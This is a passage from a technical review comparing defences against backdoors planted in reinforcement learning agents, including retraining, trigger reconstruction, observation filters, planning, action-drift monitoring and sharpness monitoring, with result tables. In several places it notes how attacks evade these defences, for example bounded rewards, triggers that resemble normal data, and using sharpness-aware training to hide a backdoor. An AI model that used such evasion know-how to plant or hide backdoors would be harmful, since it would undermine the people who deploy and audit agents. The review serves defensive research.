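Ma and colleagues tested further clean training against UNIDOOR's backdoors, training the agents for another 1 million steps in Acrobot and 5 million in Pendulum. The agents kept their normal performance. The attack success rate (ASR) fell gradually, but the backdoor never disappeared. One likely reason is that agents seldom encounter triggered states during clean training, so it does little to directly change how they respond to those states.

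They also tried *super-fine-tuning*, which varies the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) during training. It removes backdoors from other kinds of neural network better than ordinary fine-tuning does. Here, performance on the real task dropped sharply and did not recover. According to the paper's main text, the ASR fell faster than under ordinary fine-tuning, but according to the appendix, the agent forgot the backdoor faster while the ASR fell by less. Both could be true if the ASR dropped quickly and then levelled off, but the paper shows the results only as curves, without numbers.

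Ma and colleagues tested two forms of fine-tuning as defences on two small tasks. This is too little evidence for their conclusion that the instability of reinforcement learning makes traditional defences ineffective. They list two other standard methods, filtering out poisoned samples and pruning neurons, as unexplored.

Retraining gave mixed results against TrojDRL as well. In tests from *BehaviorGuard*, retraining raised the score of a triggered Breakout agent from 33 to 309, compared with 445 without the trigger. In Pong, it raised the score only from 2.1 to 3.0, compared with 16.9 without the trigger.

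### Reconstructing the trigger first

BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) make the retraining more targeted. Both try to reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tune the policy until the trigger no longer affects it, so the defender again needs the weights.

In 2025, Vyas and colleagues retested the two defences on TrojDRL and on their own attack, InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a trained agent. The table shows average game scores with each defence in place. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

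| Game | TrojDRL, SHINE | TrojDRL, BIRD | InfrectroRL, SHINE | InfrectroRL, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.0 | −20.4 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 275 | 5 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 548 | 190 | 264 |

SHINE and BIRD both repaired the TrojDRL agents but failed on InfrectroRL. They also did worse against an attack from the Q-Incept paper that keeps its rewards within bounds. On the recovery scale in *BehaviorGuard*, where 0 is the poisoned agent's performance and 1 is the clean level, SHINE scored 1.07 on ordinary attacks and 0.72 on the bounded one, while BIRD scored 0.88 and 0.64. The proposed explanation is that both defences look for unusual rewards, which this attack avoids.

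In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even after exchanging emails with its first author. They got BIRD to work and ran it on agents backdoored with SleeperNets.

### Filtering the observation

A defender who cannot retrain the agent can still change what it sees. In July 2026, Uddin and colleagues presented ORAN-DEFEND for mobile phone networks, where an operator may buy a finished control agent and have no way to inspect it. The defence sits between the network's measurements and the agent:

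1. The operator runs the agent in a trusted setting and records clean observations.
2. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which those observations vary most.
3. During use, the defence replaces each observation with the nearest point that these directions can produce. This is a *projection*.
4. If the original observation was unusually far from that point, the defence raises an alarm.

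Suppose an agent observes only download speed and upload speed, and the two are always equal in clean data, so every clean observation lies on one line. If the true observation is (3, 3) and a trigger adds (1, −1), the observation becomes (4, 2). Projecting it to the nearest point on the line gives (3, 3), which removes the trigger. If a trigger instead lowers both speeds by 2, the result is (1, 1), which is already on the line, so the projection doesn't change it.

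The projection of a triggered observation equals the projection of the clean observation plus the projection of the trigger. Projecting therefore removes the trigger entirely if it is at right angles to every normal direction, but keeps any part of it that lies along one.

In the real system, an observation holds 8 measurements at each of 20 time steps, or 160 numbers, and the filter keeps 20 directions. Uddin and colleagues estimated these directions from 2,048 clean observations, then tested the filter against adapted versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. Without the filter, the trigger lowered the average return to about −4.7. The filter brought it back to within 0.05 of the clean level for all four attacks, which they report as 100% recovery.

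However, the researchers had built these triggers to be removable. They took a change to the measurements, discarded the part that lay along the normal directions, and used only the remainder as the trigger in both training and testing. The projection was therefore almost certain to succeed. The useful finding is that the agent still did its job with 20 directions instead of 160 numbers.

The version of SleeperNets used here is the wake-segment variant rather than the original. The difference matters less for this defence than for a comparison of attacks, because the filter acts on the trigger and not on the reward used to train the agent to respond to it.

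### Triggers that resemble normal data

Uddin and colleagues then used the whole change to the measurements as the trigger, including the part along the normal directions. They describe each trigger by the fraction f of its length that is removable. This number can mislead because the removable and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths do not add up to the total. By Pythagoras' theorem, the surviving part has √(1 − f²) of the trigger's total length. The third column below applies this formula to their figures.

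| Adapted attack | Removable fraction | Length that survives | Return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

About three quarters of the SleeperNets trigger's length remains after filtering, despite a removable fraction of 67.4%, which helps explain the poor recovery. The paper gives that recovery as 22.1% in one table and 7.5% in another, so the filter left most of the damage in place by either figure.

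Uddin and colleagues attribute the outcome to the removable fraction rather than the type of attack. Four results are not enough to separate the effects of these two factors, because each attack had its own removable fraction. Their explanation is still plausible given the geometry.

An *autoencoder* filtered the same triggers much better. It is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild clean observations, and it can capture curved patterns that a projection misses. It recovered 94.7% of the lost return for SleeperNets and at least 96% for the other three attacks. The defender has to train it first, again on clean data.

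That clean data must be trustworthy. When 10% of the observations used to find the normal directions contained the trigger, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter had learned to treat the trigger as normal. The filter may need only a little clean data, though. Uddin and colleagues report full recovery from a sample of 8, which they call states in one place and episodes in another. They probably mean episodes, because eight states could define at most seven directions around their average, and the filter needs about ten to work steadily.

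UNIDOOR's triggers would pose a different problem in CartPole, where the state has only four numbers. If the agent needs all four, the defender has no direction to discard, so the projection would leave the trigger in place.

Bharti and colleagues introduced the projection method in 2022 for Atari games, and two papers from 2026 report different results for it there. When Chen and colleagues applied it to SleeperNets agents, scores stayed close to normal. In the *BehaviorGuard* tests, which used TrojDRL, it cut the Breakout score from 445 to 212 even without a trigger. Game length may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues stopped Breakout after 550 steps and Pong after the first point, so harm that builds up over a long game would hardly show.

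### Planning around the trigger

Plan2Cleanse, published in May 2026, searches for the trigger in advance. When the trigger appears during use, it chooses the agent's action by looking ahead in a simulator, without changing the agent or its observations. The defender needs a simulator that can start from the current state, but not the agent's weights or clean data.

Chen and colleagues used the SleeperNets procedure to backdoor their Pong and Breakout agents. For these games, the search divides each frame into 49 squares, paints over one square at a time and checks whether the agent's action changes. If painting over exactly one of the squares changes the action, that square gets a vote. The square with the most votes is the suspected location of the trigger.

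With a checkerboard trigger in a tenth of 1,000 frames, 60 of 64 votes went to the correct square. With a plain square trigger, 14 of 15 did. An agent with no backdoor also produced 18 votes, 9 of them for one square. Chen and colleagues dismiss those 9 because they come from less than 1% of the frames, but the plain square trigger's 14 votes come from only 1.4%, which is a narrow margin for telling a poisoned agent from a clean one.

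When the trigger appears, the defence simulates 30 to 50 continuations of 20 steps each and takes the first action of the best one. The table shows the results for trigger rates of 25% in Pong and 20% in Breakout.

| Condition | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defence | 1.000 | 22.93 |
| Trigger, no defence | 0.033 | 16.25 |
| Trigger, Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 20.50 |
| Trigger, BIRD | 0.960 | 19.90 |
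| Trigger, projection | 0.973 | 21.46 |

Plan2Cleanse recovered 95% of the lost score in Pong and 64% in Breakout. The older projection method did better in both games. However, for both BIRD and projection, the paper reports averages and standard deviations that are identical with and without the trigger. This would mean the trigger had no effect under either method, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

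Larger triggers were harder to counter. In Pong, the defended score was 0.993 for a 3-by-3-pixel square, 0.950 for 4 by 4 and 0.753 for 5 by 5. Rathbun and colleagues used a 6-by-6 checkerboard, which is larger than any trigger tested.

Chen and colleagues tested their defence on two contests between simulated robots, using BACKDOORL's method to plant backdoors triggered by the opponent's moves. Their search found a trigger in 99.7% of trials with humanoid robots and 94.6% with four-legged "ants", while an earlier defence, PolicyCleanse, found one in 60.9% and 59.5%. Planning then raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, but an unpoisoned humanoid won only 47.0%. Planning evidently makes an agent stronger whether or not it has a backdoor, so these gains overstate how much of the backdoor's effect the defence removed. With the ants, PolicyCleanse restored more of the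 win rate than planning did, reaching 40.3% compared with 31.3%.

The planning also takes a lot of computation. Each decision takes 600 to 1,000 simulated steps in the Atari games. In a mobile network simulator, 50 steps were enough, and a decision took 26 milliseconds. A car approaching a merge would need to simulate the surrounding traffic accurately in a similar time.

### Watching for unusual actions

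BehaviorGuard, also from May 2026, ignores the trigger and looks at the agent's output. The defender first records how likely the agent is to choose each action in clean runs, and by how much this varies. During use, each step gets a drift score:

drift = ½ × sum over actions of ((current probability − usual probability) / usual variation)²

For example, suppose an agent normally gives each of two moves a probability of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The drift is 1 if the probabilities shift to 0.6 and 0.4, and 9 if they shift to 0.8 and 0.2. To judge a whole run, the defence combines the average drift with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean data. It flags the run if the combined score exceeds the 95th percentile of the clean results.

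A separate rule corrects actions. If the drift has been too high for five steps in a row, the defence replaces the agent's next action half of the time with a reference action, the most common action at that step number in clean runs. This rule suits SleeperNets and UNIDOOR poorly because their backdoors act in the step where the trigger appears. If the agent was behaving normally beforehand, the first four triggered actions would go through unchanged, and one wrong move can cause a crash at a merge. The defence also chooses the reference action without regard to the current situation, so a lane change that was right at step 40 of one drive may be dangerous at step 40 of another.

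The tests covered TrojDRL on four Atari games, BACKDOORL in three competitive games, and MARNet, an attack on cooperating teams of agents. They also included attacks with sequential triggers and the bounded-reward attack from the Q-Incept paper. The tests did not include SleeperNets or UNIDOOR.

*BehaviorGuard* reports strong results against these attacks. With the trigger present, the defence raised the Seaquest score from 141 to 1,656, compared with 1,663 without the trigger. In Breakout, it raised the score from 33 to 518. The same agent scored 445 without a trigger, though the scores varied by more than 100 points. Recovery was 1.09 for the bounded-reward attack and 0.98 for a sequential trigger in single-agent games. Calibration and 1,000 test episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE.

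The stated reason to expect such results elsewhere is that every backdoored policy must shift its action probabilities, even when no trigger is present. SleeperNets' second theorem casts doubt on this, because it implies that a successful backdoor need not change normal behaviour. Real networks may still drift, but that would have to be measured on SleeperNets agents. The defence also needs a reliable record of clean behaviour, which an owner with only one suspect agent may not have. It has not been tested against attackers who deliberately keep the drift low.

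### Techniques that keep a network learning

Engineers commonly use *plasticity interventions* to keep a network able to learn new things as training goes on. These techniques were not designed as defences, but some affect backdoors. *Angel or Demon* measures how seven of them change the success of TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR.

When the attack ran from the start of training, the interventions had little effect on the ASR. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a common scale, changed it the most, lowering it by 8.8%. The interventions had more effect when the attacker planted the backdoor in an agent that was already trained. Weight clipping, which caps the size of each weight, lowered the ASR by an average of 17.5%. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, lowered it by 11.8%.

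According to the study, the cap shrinks the backdoor's few large weights, and the backdoor and the real task then compete to rebuild their connections. Clipping lowered the attacked agents' benign performance by 20.2%, but the interventions barely affected agents without a backdoor, so an unexpected loss of performance could alert the owner to an attack.

In the three robot tasks, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours networks that tolerate small changes to their weights, raised the average ASR for backdoors planted after training from 0.178 to 0.326. It also raised benign performance from 0.745 to 0.814. These figures pool all four attacks, whose success rates differed widely without SAM, so the average is weak evidence about SleeperNets or UNIDOOR alone. Weight clipping and spectral normalisation each weakened backdoors when used alone, but combining both with SAM raised the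 pooled ASR further, to 0.418.

Interventions do little to stop someone who downloads a trained agent and retrains it. According to *Angel or Demon*, such an attacker can switch off weight clipping with almost no loss in the agent's performance, and could add SAM. Spectral and layer normalisation are harder to remove because the trained network depends on them.

### Sharpness as a warning sign

The same study proposes a way to detect backdoors during training. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a number called the *loss*. The *loss landscape* is sharp if small changes to the weights make the loss rise steeply. With a single weight, the rise is roughly half the curvature times the square of the change, so a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and by 1 if it is 200. For a network, the study measures curvature in the direction where it is greatest, which is the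 largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

Backdoor attacks widened the gap between this measure's lowest and highest values by 635%, but widened the range of weight sizes by only 99%. The suggested reason is that the agent has to learn a strong response from a few odd examples with large rewards, which makes the loss curve sharply in a few directions. A defender could watch for sudden spikes or drops in the measure.

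Nobody has built this detector, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. *Angel or Demon* names two obstacles: normal sharpness differs widely between tasks, and other causes of abnormal sharpness are poorly understood. SAM is a third because it cut the sharpness of backdoored agents to about 2% of its former level. An attacker could use it to strengthen the backdoor and hide the abnormal sharpness at the same time. The method also requires someone honest to watch the training, so it can't be used when the contractor training the agent is the attacker.

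### Which defence faced which attack

An empty cell means that none of the papers discussed here reports a test of that pair. The percentages for the filters, Plan2Cleanse and BIRD show how much of the lost return or score each defence recovered.

| Defence | SleeperNets | UNIDOOR | Other attacks | Access the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on rewards | ASR of 1.5% on Highway Merge, 100% on Breakout | | TrojDRL mostly failed, Q-Incept mostly succeeded | Training rewards |
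| Fine-tuning | | ASR fell, backdoor remained | TrojDRL: mixed | Weights, clean training environment |
| Super-fine-tuning | | Real task damaged, accounts of ASR differ | | Weights, clean training environment |
| SHINE | | | TrojDRL repaired, InfrectroRL not | Weights, training environment |
| BIRD | 96% in Pong, 55% in Breakout | | TrojDRL repaired, InfrectroRL not | Weights, training environment |
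| ORAN-DEFEND, projection | Altered version: 100% if removable, otherwise 7.5% or 22.1% | | TrojDRL, BadRL, Q-Incept: 100% if removable, otherwise 0% to 100% | Observations, trusted clean runs |
| ORAN-DEFEND, autoencoder | Altered version: 94.7% | | TrojDRL, BadRL, Q-Incept: 96% to 100% | Observations, trusted clean runs |
| Projection on Atari | 97% in Pong, 78% in Breakout | | TrojDRL: partial, with lower normal scores | Observations, clean data |
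| Plan2Cleanse | 95% in Pong, 64% in Breakout | | BACKDOORL: win rates partly or fully restored | Simulator, ability to override actions |
| BehaviorGuard | | | TrojDRL, BACKDOORL, MARNet, bounded rewards: near or above normal level | Action probabilities, record of clean behaviour |
| Weight clipping, after training | ASR down 17.5%, average of four attacks | ASR down 17.5%, same average | TrojDRL, BadRL: same average | Control over training |
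| Sharpness monitoring | | | | Weights and loss during training |
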